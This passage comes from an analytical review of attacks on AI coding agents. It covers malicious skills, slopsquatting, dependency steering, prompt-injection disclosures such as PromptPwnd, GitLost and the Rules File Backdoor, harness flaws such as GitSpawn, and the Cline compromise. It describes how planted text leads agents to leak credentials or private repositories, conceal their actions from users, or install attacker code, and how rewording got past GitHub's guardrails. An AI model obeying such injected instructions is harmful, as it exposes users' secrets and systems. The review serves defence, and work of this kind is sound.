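A similar problem affects a figure from Liu and colleagues, who found 84.2% of the harmful elements in SKILL.md files and only 8.5% in scripts. These percentages group elements by the file they appear in, so a command to download and run a program counts as text if it is in SKILL.md. Such commands were the most common harmful element, so the 84.2% figure doesn't show that most attacks work by persuading the model. When classified by technique, about a third of the elements tried to manipulate the agent or hide instructions from the user.

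A skill's text changes how malware gets to run. A malicious package usually runs when someone installs or imports it, whereas a skill can present a harmful step as part of the task the user has just requested. For example, it can describe reading a password file as "setting up the login". A person would find the email skill's instruction to keep quiet suspicious, but an agent may obey it. For the 607 skills with a fake prerequisite, however, nobody knows how often the agent installed it and how often the user did. If the user did, the attack would have worked much the same without an agent.

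Attacks that consist only of instructions may also be less reliable. Guo and colleagues had a model generate thousands of malicious skills and tested them with the coding agent OpenCode. Of the skills that relied on harmful code, 94.5% passed the test, compared with 75.8% of those that relied on instructions alone. The second figure overstates how often the attacks worked, because a skill also passed if the agent recognised the instruction and refused. Lower reliability could be one reason attackers have mostly used conventional malware so far.

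Researchers may also have found mostly conventional malware because it is easier to find. Guo and colleagues started from public reports, largely by security companies, and then searched for more skills by the same accounts, which was bound to make large campaigns dominate the collection. A lone skill with a subtle instruction might never have appeared in a report.

Twelve of the 703 skills (1.7%) targeted the agent itself. Some tried to give it a new identity or purpose, and one told it to stop explaining its actions to the user. Another added a setting to Claude Code that downloaded and ran the attacker's code at the start of every later session. The attack continued even if the user never used the skill again, and a user who deleted the skill would also have to find and remove the setting.

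## Measurements of the packages that models recommend

A coding agent can install an attacker's package even if nobody has planted text for it to read, because language models sometimes recommend packages that don't exist, and an attacker can register those names. Researchers call these errors package hallucinations. Package names follow conventions, so a model that predicts likely text can combine familiar parts into a plausible but unregistered name. In Python, the name used to load a package can also differ from its name in the registry, and models mix up the two.

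An invented package name is usually harmless, because the installer can't find it in the registry and reports an error. But anyone with an email address can publish on PyPI or npm, and neither registry reviews first uploads. An attacker can therefore ask models for code, look for package names that don't exist and publish a malicious package under one of them. A user whose model later invents the same name may then install the attacker's package. Security researchers call this "slopsquatting", a blend of "AI slop" and "typosquatting", the older trick of registering misspelled versions of popular names.

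The security researcher Bar Lanyado tried this with an empty package, which received more than 30,000 downloads in three months. Mirrors and security scanners download packages automatically, so not every download came from someone the name misled. However, the name also appeared in the README of an Alibaba research project.

### When the agent runs the install command

A developer who copies an install command from a chatbot can read it briefly before running it. Bagmar and Saraf (2026), in *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised*, argue that this brief look has helped limit the damage from careless installation, and that coding agents remove it by running the command themselves, often without asking. None of the four harnesses they tested automatically checked a package's name, source or version before installing it.

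Bagmar and Saraf watched agents install packages. The wrong names in their tests came from tampered project files, not from the model's own mistakes. Across nine combinations of harness and model, the agent tried to install a package under a wrong name in 91 of 1,080 runs (8.4%). In 68 of those runs, it pointed out the problem only after issuing the command, when a malicious package's code could already have run.

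Studies of invented package names have mostly examined models' answers to questions, rather than what agents install. Their rates may overstate how many invented names end up in an agent's finished work, since an agent that gets an error from the installer can look for another package. But the installer won't report a missing package if an attacker has registered the name.

### The 2024 baseline

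In *We Have a Package for You!*, Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2025) made the first systematic measurement of how often models recommend packages that do not exist. They took questions from Stack Overflow, a site where programmers help each other, and had a model write more from the descriptions of popular packages. They collected 576,000 code samples in Python and JavaScript from 16 models available in early 2024. On average, 5.2% of the packages that the three commercial models recommended, all from OpenAI, did not exist. For the 13 open models, which anyone can download and run, the average was 21.7%.

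An attacker who registers an invented package name needs models to recommend it again. The researchers took 500 questions that had produced an invented name and asked each one ten more times. The same name came back all ten times in 43% of cases and never in 39%, so many of these errors are repeatable enough to exploit. But 81% of the distinct invented names came from only one model, which limited how many people an attacker could reach by registering one name.

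Only 7% of the models' output contained an install command. To find the other packages, the researchers asked each model what its code required, then gave it the original question again and asked which packages the task would need. Many of the package names therefore come from answers to these follow-up questions and might not appear in the code.

### The same questions two years later

In April 2026, the independent researcher Aleksandr Churilov asked five newer models the same questions and collected 199,840 answers. The November version of Churilov (2026), *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, replaces all earlier figures. Previous versions compared names with outdated lists and counted some correct Python code as mistakes.

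For the new version, Churilov checked each candidate name against the live registries by two methods, in two rounds at least 12 hours apart. Churilov counted a name as absent only if no check found it. Churilov also used the dates when packages first appeared to identify names that someone had registered after a model invented them.

| Model | Invented share of package mentions | Answers with an invented package | Questions refused |
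|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63% | 2.34% | 1.27% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09% | 2.75% | 18.77% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77% | 3.39% | 8.11% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.80% | 2.66% | 1.97% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.02% | 2.15% | 31.51% |

GPT-5.4-mini has the highest rate in the first column and the lowest in the second. It refused or gave no usable code on almost a third of the questions, and an answer without code can't contain an invented package. Churilov ran it at its lowest reasoning setting to save money, so it might do better in normal use.

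All five models did worse in Python than in JavaScript, the reverse of the 2024 result. In Python, between 4.4% and 6.0% of the packages they mentioned did not exist, compared with 1.7% to 2.9% in JavaScript.

The overall range of 3.6% to 5.0% is close to the 2024 figures for commercial models, the lowest of which was GPT-4 Turbo's 3.59%. DeepSeek V3.2, the only open model in the new study, does not stand out from the commercial ones as open models did in 2024. The comparison is too rough to show that open models have caught up or that commercial ones have stopped improving. Churilov took names only from install commands and from the lines that load packages, whereas Spracklen and colleagues also asked the models which packages they needed. The questions have also been public since January 2025, so the newer models may have seen them in training, which would lower their rates.

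These results can change with the rules for what counts as an invented package. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) reports an average rate of invented packages of 24.7% for eight models in Python. The rate rises to 32.3% if modules that come with Python, which need no installation, are also counted as invented.

### Names that all the models invent

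Churilov found 104 package names that all five models invented, 88 for PyPI and 16 for npm. An attacker who registered one of them could reach users of models from four companies. Churilov suggests that the models learned the same informal names from the same tutorials and forum posts, or extended the same naming conventions too far. If so, one company could not solve the problem for everyone by changing how it trains its own model.

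An outsider can't register all 104 names. Four of the npm names are in an existing organisation's section of the registry, and PyPI's rules block some names. PyPI's security team reviewed an earlier version of the list, but Churilov has not established how many of the current PyPI names can be registered.

### Who registers invented names

Churilov's list became public by accident on April 30, 2026, one day after Churilov sent it privately to PyPI and the security company Socket, and it stayed public until November 7. The accident made it possible to test whether publishing invented names encourages people to register them. By November 7, people had registered one of the 104 names on the list (1.0%) and 24 of the 2,178 other invented names (1.1%).

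This makes a rush to register the published names unlikely, but it can't rule out a smaller effect. The main comparison matched names by length and by how often the models used them. Its margin of error allowed an increase of 2.5 percentage points, which would more than triple a rate of 1%. Few people may have noticed the list, since one public archive that contained it recorded only 20 downloads.

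Of the 25 registered packages, one contained malware, which npm removed. Two were empty, including one whose publisher described it as a name reservation. Churilov did not inspect the contents of the other 22. Most of the 25 could be harmless, because researchers and defenders also reserve names to keep attackers from using them. A developer with no interest in AI may also choose a name because it describes what the package does, and a model could have invented the same name for the same reason. Churilov had no comparison group of equally plausible names that no model had suggested, so the study can't show that the models' mistakes caused any of these registrations.

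The models also suggested at least 23 names of malicious packages that the registries had already removed, 13 on npm and ten on PyPI. The immediate danger on npm is low because the registry has put its own placeholders under all 13 names. It is less clear whether someone could register the ten PyPI names again.

### How often a recommendation points to a registered name

Suppose models invent 4% of the packages they mention, and someone registers 1% of the invented names within six months. Then about 4 mentions in 10,000 (0.04 × 0.01 = 0.0004) point to an invented name that someone registers in that time.

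This calculation wrongly assumes that models use every invented name equally often. The 104 shared names are fewer than 5% of the 2,282 distinct invented names, but they make up 2,699 of the 6,363 invented mentions, or 42%. On average, each shared name appeared about 26 times, and each of the others less than twice.

If each of the 25 registered names had appeared 26 times, they would account for about 10% of invented mentions, and the estimate would be about 41 in 10,000. It would be less than 2 in 10,000 if each had appeared only once. An attacker would prefer the common names, but only one of the 25 was on the shared list. Using the average frequency for each group brings the estimate back to about 4 in 10,000.

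The rate for malicious packages is probably lower. If only the one confirmed case among the 25 was malicious, the rate is about one mention in 60,000. If the 22 packages that Churilov did not inspect were also malicious, it would again be almost 4 in 10,000. Neither figure measures successful attacks, because a user or agent still has to install the package while the malware is available.

### Steering a model towards a chosen package

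Slopsquatting depends on a mistake that the model makes on its own. *Trust Me, Import This* (Liu, Hsu and colleagues, May 2026) studies a more active method called dependency steering, in which the attacker publishes a package and distributes a skill that makes a model favour that package during ordinary programming tasks.

The researchers tested five open models, the largest with 32 billion parameters. The attacker's chosen package appeared in 21% to 36% of answers from Phi-4-mini, the most resistant model, and in 62% to 100% of answers from Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, depending on the set of questions. The largest of the three Qwen models was the easiest to steer on all four sets, so a bigger model was no safer in this test.

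These rates apply to tasks where a similar, legitimate package would have been useful, not to programming in general. The main experiment also maximised the attack's success without requiring the skill to look innocent. When Liu, Hsu and colleagues removed the package's name from the skill or disguised it heavily, the success rate fell to zero. A reviewer who looks up every package a skill mentions might therefore notice the attack, although the attack still worked with milder disguises.

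Only two of the eight automated scanner set-ups the researchers tried classified the skills as malicious, and a third rated them low risk. After the researchers revised one skill in response to those two scanners, one of them reported no problem and the other lowered its verdict from malicious to suspicious. The revised skill still got the chosen package into about 66% of answers.

The study did not include commercial coding agents, and it measured what the models wrote rather than what anyone installed. A commercial agent might refuse to install a recommended package or ask the user about it.

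### Checking names against the registry

One defence is to look up relevant packages before the model answers and add them to its prompt, although the model can still recommend others. In *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code*, this cut the average share of invented Python packages from 24.7% to 11.5%.

*PackMonitor* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that restricts the package names a model can write in install commands to a list of 706,618 packages on PyPI. The system follows the model's output and intervenes when the model begins to write a package name in such a command. At each step, it blocks every continuation that could not lead to a name on the list.

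Without PackMonitor, 3.3% to 8.4% of the packages recommended by five open models from 2023 and 2024 were invented. PackMonitor reduced this to zero, as its design guarantees, so the more informative results concern its side effects. Answers took 7% to 28% longer, an increase of less than 0.6 seconds in every case. The models' scores on a standard programming test did not change, but that test asks for short functions and hardly involves install commands, so PackMonitor was unlikely to affect the scores.

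PackMonitor needs access to the model's word-by-word choices, so users of most commercial models would have to wait for the vendor to add something like it. The version the researchers tested covers install commands in chat answers but not the files where projects list their dependencies, which coding agents often edit directly.

A more serious problem is that a package can exist and still be malicious. Spracklen and colleagues pointed out that checking a name against the registry's list fails once an attacker has registered that name. A list from before the registration would block the malicious package, but it would also block every legitimate package published after the list was made. PackMonitor's developers recommend updating the list regularly, which would eventually let the attacker's package in. A company could avoid this by approving packages individually, but that would mean more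 work for its staff.

Checking that a package exists also doesn't establish that it is the right one. In *Names Can Hurt* (Raj and Sahu, 2026), a small study of models that people can run themselves, a detector flagged 179 recommendations as suspicious, and 90 of these were for packages already on PyPI. An existence check would have accepted all 90. They are weak evidence of danger, though, because the detector relied mainly on signs such as a missing link to GitHub, and 36 of the 90 were for a single name. A system like PackMonitor could make wrong recommendations of real packages more common, because it forces a model that was about to invent a name to finish with a real one, which may belong to an unrelated or malicious package.

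The harness can also check package names, which works with commercial models. *YUL* (Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus, 2026) describes an extension for Claude Code and OpenCode that looks up each dependency before the agent writes it to a project file. If the package doesn't exist, the extension blocks the change and tells the agent to choose a real one. The researchers demonstrated this by asking Claude Code to add a nonexistent package without checking the registry. Their main experiment measured outdated versions, so it doesn't show how often agents invent names in normal work.

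YUL also requires the newest release of every package, which would be the wrong choice if an attacker had just compromised that release. In 11 runs, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash flagged YUL's correction as a possible prompt injection, and in two of them it kept the outdated version. OpenCode had passed on the correction as a tool error without identifying its source. Claude Opus 5.5 accepted the same kind of correction in Claude Code, where the system prompt includes an instruction to treat such messages as coming from the user.

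## Vulnerabilities reported in coding agents on the market

Security researchers also attack commercial coding agents. They usually look for one attack that works, rather than running hundreds of trials to measure a success rate. They report the attack privately to the vendor, which may pay them a reward called a bug bounty, and they publish an account later. A flaw in particular versions of a product may get a CVE, an identifier in a public catalogue that security software uses to warn people whose version is out of date.

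A working demonstration proves that an attack is possible under the researchers' conditions. It doesn't show how often the attack would succeed against other users, or whether criminals have tried it. Many of those who report these flaws also sell protection against them. Daelman's *PromptPwnd*, an account of one such attack from the company Aikido Security, recommends Aikido's own scanner as the first way to check whether a project is affected. This commercial interest is a reason to be wary of words like "critical" and of estimates of how many companies are at risk. It is a weaker reason to doubt that a flaw exists, especially once the agent's vendor has fixed it.

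Most of the well-known disclosures depend on misleading the model. Others exploit the harness and work with any model, or before any model has run.

### Attacks that mislead the model

Pillar Security described the Rules File Backdoor attack in March 2025. The attacker controls a rule file, which a developer might copy from the web or accept as a contribution. The file contains instructions in Unicode characters that most programs don't display (Karliner, 2025, *New Vulnerability in GitHub Copilot and Cursor*). A person sees ordinary coding advice, but the model also receives the hidden text and adds malicious code to the project. The agent needs no special permissions because the attack only requires it to write code.

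In May 2025, GitHub (2025) began warning people who view a file on its website if the file contains hidden Unicode text, and referred readers to Pillar's report. The warning doesn't remove the characters, so an agent that reads a copy on the developer's machine still receives them. It also doesn't help against malicious rules written in visible text. In the AIShellJack experiments later that year, such rules usually got a harmful step into the project's code, even though the models were newer than those Pillar attacked.

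In May, Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) described the attack that Willison used to illustrate his lethal trifecta. An outsider writes an issue in a public repository. When the repository's owner asks an agent to work on that repository through GitHub's MCP server, the agent reads the issue. As heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* explains, the server acts through the owner's account, so the agent can also open the owner's private repositories. In the demonstration, the issue led the agent to publish private data.

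DevClass' *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP* reports that Invariant's researchers called the problem architectural. The server's code had no bug to fix. The researchers said developers could avoid the problem by checking each action before approving it, but suspected that many people chose "always allow". Anthropic later found that users approve nearly all permission prompts, which makes that suspicion look reasonable.

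GitHub (2025) added a partial defence in August. Its MCP server now scans tool calls that involve public repositories for credentials, such as access tokens, before they can leak. This protects the data most useful to an attacker, but an agent could still publish a private design document or customer list, because these contain no credentials to detect. A user can prevent the whole attack by giving the server a token that covers only the public repository, but will then need a new token for each project.

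#### Agents that a stranger can start

In Invariant's scenario, the attacker has to wait for the user to ask about the repository. PromptPwnd, which Aikido disclosed in December 2025, does not depend on a user's request. In Google's project for Gemini CLI, its command-line coding agent, an automated workflow used the agent to sort new issues. Anyone could file an issue, and the workflow copied the issue's title and text into the model's prompt.

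Google had restricted the triage agent to four shell commands, which let it print text and view, edit or comment on issues. The job's environment contained a key for Google's model service, a Google Cloud token and a GitHub token. Daelman filed an issue with instructions that looked like extra project rules, and the model edited the issue to include two of these, using only commands that its job required. On a public project, anyone could then have read the credentials.

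Daelman tested this on a private copy of the project with test credentials, so no real secret leaked. Google fixed the workflow within four days. Anthropic's and OpenAI's actions refuse by default to run for people without write access, so their users were exposed only if they had changed that setting. A project using OpenAI's action would also have had to loosen another protection. With Anthropic's check switched off, Daelman could almost always obtain a privileged GitHub token, even when the prompt didn't include the stranger's text and Claude looked it up itself.

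Aikido says that at least five Fortune 500 companies are affected, meaning that they had a risky workflow, not that anyone attacked them. It also says that only some workflows have confirmed exploit paths. The later survey of workflow files by Wang and colleagues is better evidence of how common the problem is. Aikido also calls its work the first confirmed real-world demonstration that prompt injection can compromise a CI pipeline. CyberScoop attributes this claim to Daelman, who elsewhere in the same account says only that it is "one of the first".

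Comment and Control, an attack published in April 2026, worked on agents from several companies: Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review, Google's Gemini CLI Action and GitHub's Copilot Agent. SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* credits the attack to the security engineer Aonan Guan, with Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University. An outsider controlled a pull request's title, an issue's text or a comment, and the agents that read it were running in jobs that held credentials. In one case, Claude Code revealed an API key after reading a pull request's title.

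However, Isbarov and colleagues later failed to mislead three Claude models through the text of issues and pull requests in their live tests. The two results are compatible because Guan's team needed only one wording that worked on one product, while Isbarov and colleagues tried a fixed set of attacks on a different action.

All three vendors paid Guan a bounty, but none assigned a CVE or published a security advisory, according to VibecodedThis's *Researchers Hijacked Claude Code, Gemini CLI, and GitHub Copilot Using GitHub Comments*. A project that had pinned its workflow to an older version of an action would therefore have received no automatic warning. Prompt injection is awkward to record as a CVE because an entry normally lists the affected versions and the one that fixes the flaw, and a vendor can rarely promise that a model will resist every rewording of an attack from a certain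 version on. The vendors could still have published advice on which permissions to remove.

#### A repository that looks clean

*Clone This Repo and I Own Your Machine* (Hall and Engelbrecht, June 2026) describes an attack on Claude Code through a project that a developer chooses to download. Hall and Engelbrecht work at 0DIN, Mozilla's programme for finding flaws in AI systems. The attacker controls only a public repository and a server on the internet, and Claude Code can run commands on the developer's machine.

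The developer asks Claude Code to get the project running. Claude Code installs the project's dependencies and tries to start the program, which stops with an error message containing an instruction to complete a set-up step first. Claude Code runs that step, as a person probably would. The set-up script then fetches text from the attacker's server and runs it as a command, which gives the attacker remote control of the machine with all the developer's permissions. The terminal shows only two lines of routine output.

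The harmful command is stored outside the repository, where the attacker can replace it at any time without changing the project. But the script that downloads and runs it is in the repository for anyone to read, so Hall and Engelbrecht go too far when they say that the repository contains no malicious code and that no scanner would ever catch the attack. Malicious skills often download and run programs in the same way, so defenders already know to look for this pattern. A reviewer could still overlook it in a long script, since legitimate installers often work the same way.

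The demonstration has no reported success rate. The closest measurement is from the CIPR benchmark, where data reached the attacker in about a quarter of the runs in which Codex set up a project containing harmful code. That measurement involved a different agent and a cruder attack, so the success rate for this attack could be higher or lower.

It is also debatable how far Claude Code was misled, because the instructions were the project's real ones and a developer who followed them by hand would have lost control of the machine in the same way. Hall and Engelbrecht want agents to show the user everything a set-up command will run, including any scripts it calls and whatever those scripts download. This would have exposed the attack to a user who read the output. The harness would also have to run exactly the text it had shown, because the attacker's server could send something different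 if the harness downloaded it again.

#### Private files in a public comment

GitLost, from July 2026, resembles Invariant's attack but needs no user to start the agent. GitHub's Agentic Workflows feature lets teams describe an automated job in plain language and have Claude or Copilot carry it out. In *GitLost*, Levi describes a workflow that started when someone assigned an issue. The agent read the issue's title and text and posted a comment in reply. It could also read the organisation's other repositories, including private ones.

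Researchers at Noma Security, where Levi works, filed a public issue that looked like a request from a sales executive after a customer meeting. An automated rule assigned the issue, and the agent then fetched a README from a private test repository and posted its contents as a public comment. GitHub had guardrails meant to stop this, and Levi tried several variations of the text before one got past them.

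The attacker needs a GitHub account, which is free, although Levi calls the attacker "unauthenticated" and says that the attack needs no access or credentials. More importantly, the workflow must have permission to read private repositories. A team might grant this so that the agent can answer questions using internal documentation. But an agent that answers strangers in public needs to read only what strangers may see. If a team limits the agent to that, it doesn't depend on the guardrails to protect its private code.

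Invariant and Noma attacked different products 14 months apart, but both attacks relied on an agent having access to private data, a stranger's text and a public place to write. Models improved a great deal in that time, and the newer product had guardrails designed to stop this attack, but a researcher still got past them by repeatedly rewording the request. Nasr and colleagues had similar results when they attacked published defences.

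### IDEsaster, which needed the model and the editor

In December 2025, the security researcher Ari Marzouk grouped more than 30 flaws in AI-assisted code editors, including Cursor and GitHub Copilot, under the name IDEsaster. An IDE, or integrated development environment, is a code editor with tools for building and testing software. Like the attacks above, these start with injected text, but they do their damage through an old feature of the editor.

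The injected text leads the agent to change a file with a tool it is allowed to use. The change can look minor, such as a new value in a settings file, but the editor acts on it automatically, for example by starting a program or contacting a website. Editors had worked this way for years, and it was reasonably safe while only the developer could edit the settings. Adding an agent gave outsiders an indirect way to edit them.

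Such an attack fails if the model ignores the injected text. It also fails if the harness requires the user's approval before any edit to a settings file, even when the model follows the injected text. Vendors can therefore fix these flaws in ordinary code, one feature at a time, but they have to find every feature of the editor that reacts to a file.

### Flaws in the harness

#### GitSpawn

On 1 September 2026, the company Manifold Security disclosed GitSpawn, a set of eight flaws in seven command-line coding agents, including Claude Code, Codex and Cursor. When a coding agent starts, its harness calls Git, the program that records a project's history, to find out which branch is open and which files have changed. Git first reads the project's settings, which can specify a program for Git to run during such checks. If an attacker wrote those settings, Git runs the attacker's program, whether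 or not the model has read anything.

Heaton (2026), in *The repo someone sent you can run code before you read it*, quotes Manifold's explanation that "the vulnerability is not in the model". The program runs with the user's permissions, without an approval prompt and outside the agent's sandbox. In Claude Code and Hermes Agent, it ran before the user had accepted the prompt that asks whether to trust the project, so declining would not have stopped it. In Qwen Code it ran before the user had logged in, and in Grok Build it ran at the first keystroke.

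The attack doesn't work through an ordinary GitHub clone, the easiest way to reach many people, because cloning doesn't copy a repository's local Git settings. Digital Matters' *GitSpawn* (2026) warns that zip files and shared folders can include them. Plausible targets include a job applicant who receives a coding exercise as a zip file, or a consultant whose client shares a folder.

Four of the eight flaws had no fix at publication, according to The Hacker News' *Malicious .git Configs Can Make Claude, Codex, Cursor, and Other AI Agents* (2026). OpenAI published three CVEs for flaws of this kind in Codex. The company's description confirms Manifold's account that the program ran outside the sandbox and without approval.

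The problem was also well known. The blogger paddo (2026) notes in *Opening the Folder Was the Exploit* that the editor Visual Studio Code fixed the same kind of flaw in 2021. The company Sonar found it in Claude Code in April 2026 and Anthropic fixed it, but it came back in June, and a second route was still open on the day Manifold published. Vendors said that five of Manifold's eight reports duplicated earlier ones. If several teams found the same flaws independently, attackers could have found them too, though this isn't evidence that any did.

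Similar flaws have come from other programs that a harness starts. GitLab's *CVE-2025-59828* (2025) records one in Claude Code from September 2025. The harness checked the version of Yarn, a tool for installing JavaScript packages. Certain versions of Yarn loaded plugins listed in the project's settings before reporting their version, so an outsider's code could run before the user had agreed to trust the folder. Anthropic fixed this, and users with automatic updates received the new version. Datadog Security Labs describes a case in Codex where a project's settings can define a local MCP server, which starts when the project opens, before anyone has used its tools.

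In each case, the harness's developers treated a routine step as harmless. For example, when a harness checks a program's version, the program may first load whatever the project specifies. To prevent such flaws, developers have to check every program that their harness starts before the user agrees to trust the project, and check again after each update.

#### Plugin4Shell

A plugin is an add-on that can bundle skills, tools and scripts for an agent. Users commonly install plugins from a marketplace. The publisher could change a plugin after the marketplace has reviewed it, a "rug pull" that also threatens users of MCP servers. Marketplaces guard against this by pinning, which means recording a 40-character code that identifies the exact version they reviewed. The agent is supposed to install only that version.

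AIR's *Plugin4Shell*, published on 17 September 2026, shows that four of the most widely used agents (Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI) requested the pinned version of a plugin but never checked that they had received it. Someone who controlled the plugin's repository could therefore make the agent install different code. According to Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026), the pin would still appear to have worked, so neither the user nor the marketplace would have had an obvious reason to investigate.

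AIR calls this a "zero-click" attack, because the victim doesn't have to open a file or approve a command. The attacker still must control a plugin that people use, either by publishing a popular one or by taking over the account of an existing plugin's owner. A marketplace can't completely solve the problem, because the agent on the user's machine decides which code to install.

To fix the flaw, the agent only has to compare the plugin it downloaded with the pin and stop if they differ. In *Plugin4Shell*, Constantin (2026) reported on 21 September that two of the four vendors had corrected their agents, OpenAI with version 0.146.0 of Codex and Anthropic with version 2.1.179 of Claude Code. Copilot users were still waiting for a fix from Microsoft. Google said it would not fix Gemini CLI because it was retiring the product, so people who keep using it will stay exposed.

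AIR sells a plugin marketplace and a filter, and says that customers who used them were not affected. It also calls Plugin4Shell the first supply-chain vulnerability in the world of AI agents, although it reports in the same account that its own researchers had earlier spread a malicious skill through a marketplace. The "millions of agents" in the account's title are those that could have been vulnerable. These claims deserve some scepticism, but two vendors changed their products in response, which is good evidence that the flaw was real.

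### What a better model would change

Suppose 1,000 developers open a malicious project whose text misleads their model one time in ten. About 100 of them suffer an attack. If the vendor releases a model that the text misleads only one time in 100, the number drops to about ten, though an attacker can respond by rewording the text. If the project instead exploits a harness flaw like GitSpawn, and all 1,000 developers have a vulnerable version of the harness, the attacker's program runs on all 1,000 machines with either model. If 900 of the developers then install a corrected version, the other 100 remain exposed.

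The table compares the two kinds of remedy for each disclosure.

| Disclosure | Would a model that ignored the planted text stop it? | A change outside the model that would |
|---|---|---|
| Rules File Backdoor | Yes | Reveal hidden characters and review rule files before use |
| GitHub MCP server | Yes | Limit the token to the public repository |
| PromptPwnd | Yes | Keep credentials away from the agent, or run it only for trusted authors |
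| Comment and Control | Yes | The same as for PromptPwnd |
| 0DIN's repository | Only if it also inspected the set-up script | Set up unfamiliar projects on a machine with nothing to steal |
| GitLost | Yes | Deny the agent access to private repositories |
| IDEsaster | Yes | Ask the user before the agent edits settings |
| GitSpawn | No | Ignore the project's Git settings at start-up |
| Plugin4Shell | No | Check the installed plugin against the pin |

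Every attack that misleads a model can also be stopped without improving the model. Google fixed its workflow that was vulnerable to PromptPwnd in four days, far faster than anyone could train a model to resist prompt injection. Such fixes often make an agent less useful. A triage agent that runs only for trusted authors can't sort strangers' issues, for example, though checking a plugin against its pin doesn't limit honest users.

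More capable models could make some attacks more likely to succeed. 0DIN's repository attack works because the agent keeps going after an error, and an agent that gave up would not reach the harmful script. In the CIPR benchmark, agents that completed less of their work tended to leak less data. But a more capable model might also read the script first and notice the problem, and one demonstration isn't enough to tell which effect is stronger.

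Demonstrations of the two kinds of flaw also carry different weight as evidence. A harness usually behaves the same way every time, so an attack that works once should work on any machine with the same version and set-up, though it is unknown how many people have that set-up. A model may refuse an attack that worked before, and Levi succeeded only after several variations had failed. GitLost is therefore good evidence that a persistent attacker can get through, but it is of little use for estimating the chance that any one issue will.

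A sandbox doesn't necessarily contain attacks that bypass the model. The Codex sandbox restricts the shell commands that the model requests, but in GitSpawn the harness called Git directly, so the attacker's program started outside the sandbox. Running the entire agent on a separate virtual machine, with no personal files or long-lived credentials, limits the damage whether or not the attack involves the model.

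## Attacks that reached real users

Researchers who demonstrate an attack normally stop before anyone gets hurt, but at least six incidents between July 2025 and May 2026 involved attackers who were not researchers. In each case, the affected organisation, or the company the attackers impersonated, has confirmed what happened. The attackers probably got in through a coding agent in only one of these incidents, the unauthorised release of Cline's command-line tool.

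### The Cline release

Cline is the open-source coding agent that Isbarov and colleagues later included in their live tests. On 21 December 2025, its maintainers added an automated job that used Claude to sort new issues on GitHub. They gave Claude a shell and switched off the write-access check in Anthropic's GitHub action, so any GitHub user could start the job. Cline's *Post-mortem* calls such an arrangement "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access".

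The triage job's GitHub token could read the code but not change it. However, the job shared a cache, a store of files that GitHub keeps so that later jobs run faster, with the job that published Cline's nightly test versions. Someone who took control of the triage job could leave altered files in the cache, and the nightly job would later run them. A stranger's issue could therefore expose the nightly job's publishing credentials, which the agent itself never had. Cline required a maintainer's approval for production releases, but npm treated the nightly and production versions as one package, so a token stolen from the nightly job could publish either.

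The security researcher Adnan Khan reported the flaw privately on 1 January 2026. He writes in *Clinejection* that he tried to reach the company for more than five weeks and received only a ticket number. He had copied the set-up into a test repository, where Claude Opus 4.5 followed his planted instruction in every attempt, though he doesn't say how many he made. He published his findings on 9 February, and Cline removed the job within 30 minutes.

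By then, someone else had probably got in. Khan noticed odd failures in the nightly job between 31 January and 3 February that matched the traces left by a testing tool he had released publicly. On 10 February, someone emailed him anonymously, claiming to have working credentials for publishing Cline. Khan passed this on, and Cline replied the next day that it had replaced all of them. But its staff had deleted the wrong npm token. The npm page they used to check showed no active tokens, but the exposed one still worked.

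At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on 17 February, someone used that token to publish version 2.3.0 of the command-line tool. The only change from the previous version was an added installation step that also installed OpenClaw, the personal assistant agent, without asking the user. A monitoring system run by the company StepSecurity flagged the release 14 minutes later, according to Likhith (2026), but the release stayed up for about eight hours until Cline replaced it. The package was downloaded about 4,000 times in that period. Some of those downloads would have been automatic, but Briefly's *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems* reports that Microsoft saw a small rise in OpenClaw installations that day, so the release did reach real machines.

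Cline describes the impact as low, because OpenClaw is legitimate software and nobody's data was taken. This is fair, but the harm stayed low because of the attacker's choice, not because of a defence. The attacker could have used the same token to publish malware. Until 9 February, the nightly job also held credentials for Cline's editor extension, which had about five million installs. Cline did replace those credentials correctly.

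Neither account proves that the attacker came in through the agent. The post-mortem explains how someone could have obtained the token that way but doesn't say that this attacker did, and Khan calls it only the most obvious path. The evidence is consistent with that path, since the failures began six weeks after the maintainers added the agent and affected the job that this path leads to. The general method was also public, because Aikido had published its PromptPwnd research in December. Once the attacker had the token, they didn't need an agent, because npm runs installation steps for any package.

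Cline removed its AI triage jobs and said that any future automation would be read-only, without a shell. It stopped using the cache in jobs that handle publishing credentials, and it replaced the long-lived npm token with short-lived credentials tied to a particular workflow, a system called trusted publishing. Staff must now test that an old credential no longer works. Keeping the cache away from release jobs may have been more important than adopting trusted publishing, which might not have been enough alone. In May 2026, attackers published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages from the TanStack project within six minutes. They abused both the cache and trusted publishing, according to Appwrite's *The TanStack npm attack shows how fragile modern JavaScript supply chains can*.

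### Five other incidents

Coding agents had a different part in the other confirmed cases.

| Incident | How the attacker got in | Part played by coding agents | Did the harm need an agent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Q extension, July 2025 | An access token with too many permissions | Tool after entry | No harm occurred, because the code failed |
| Nx packages, August 2025 | A flaw in an ordinary workflow | Tool after entry | No |
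| postmark-mcp, September 2025 | An impostor package on npm | Their users were the target | No |
| Cline, February 2026 | Probably the issue-handling agent | Probably the way in | Probably for the entry, not for the installation |
| Trivy extension, early 2026 | A misconfigured workflow and a stolen token | Tool after entry | Probably, for this version of the malware |
| Red Hat packages, May 2026 | A malicious editor extension | Their settings were probably a target | No |

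#### Malware that used the victim's own agent

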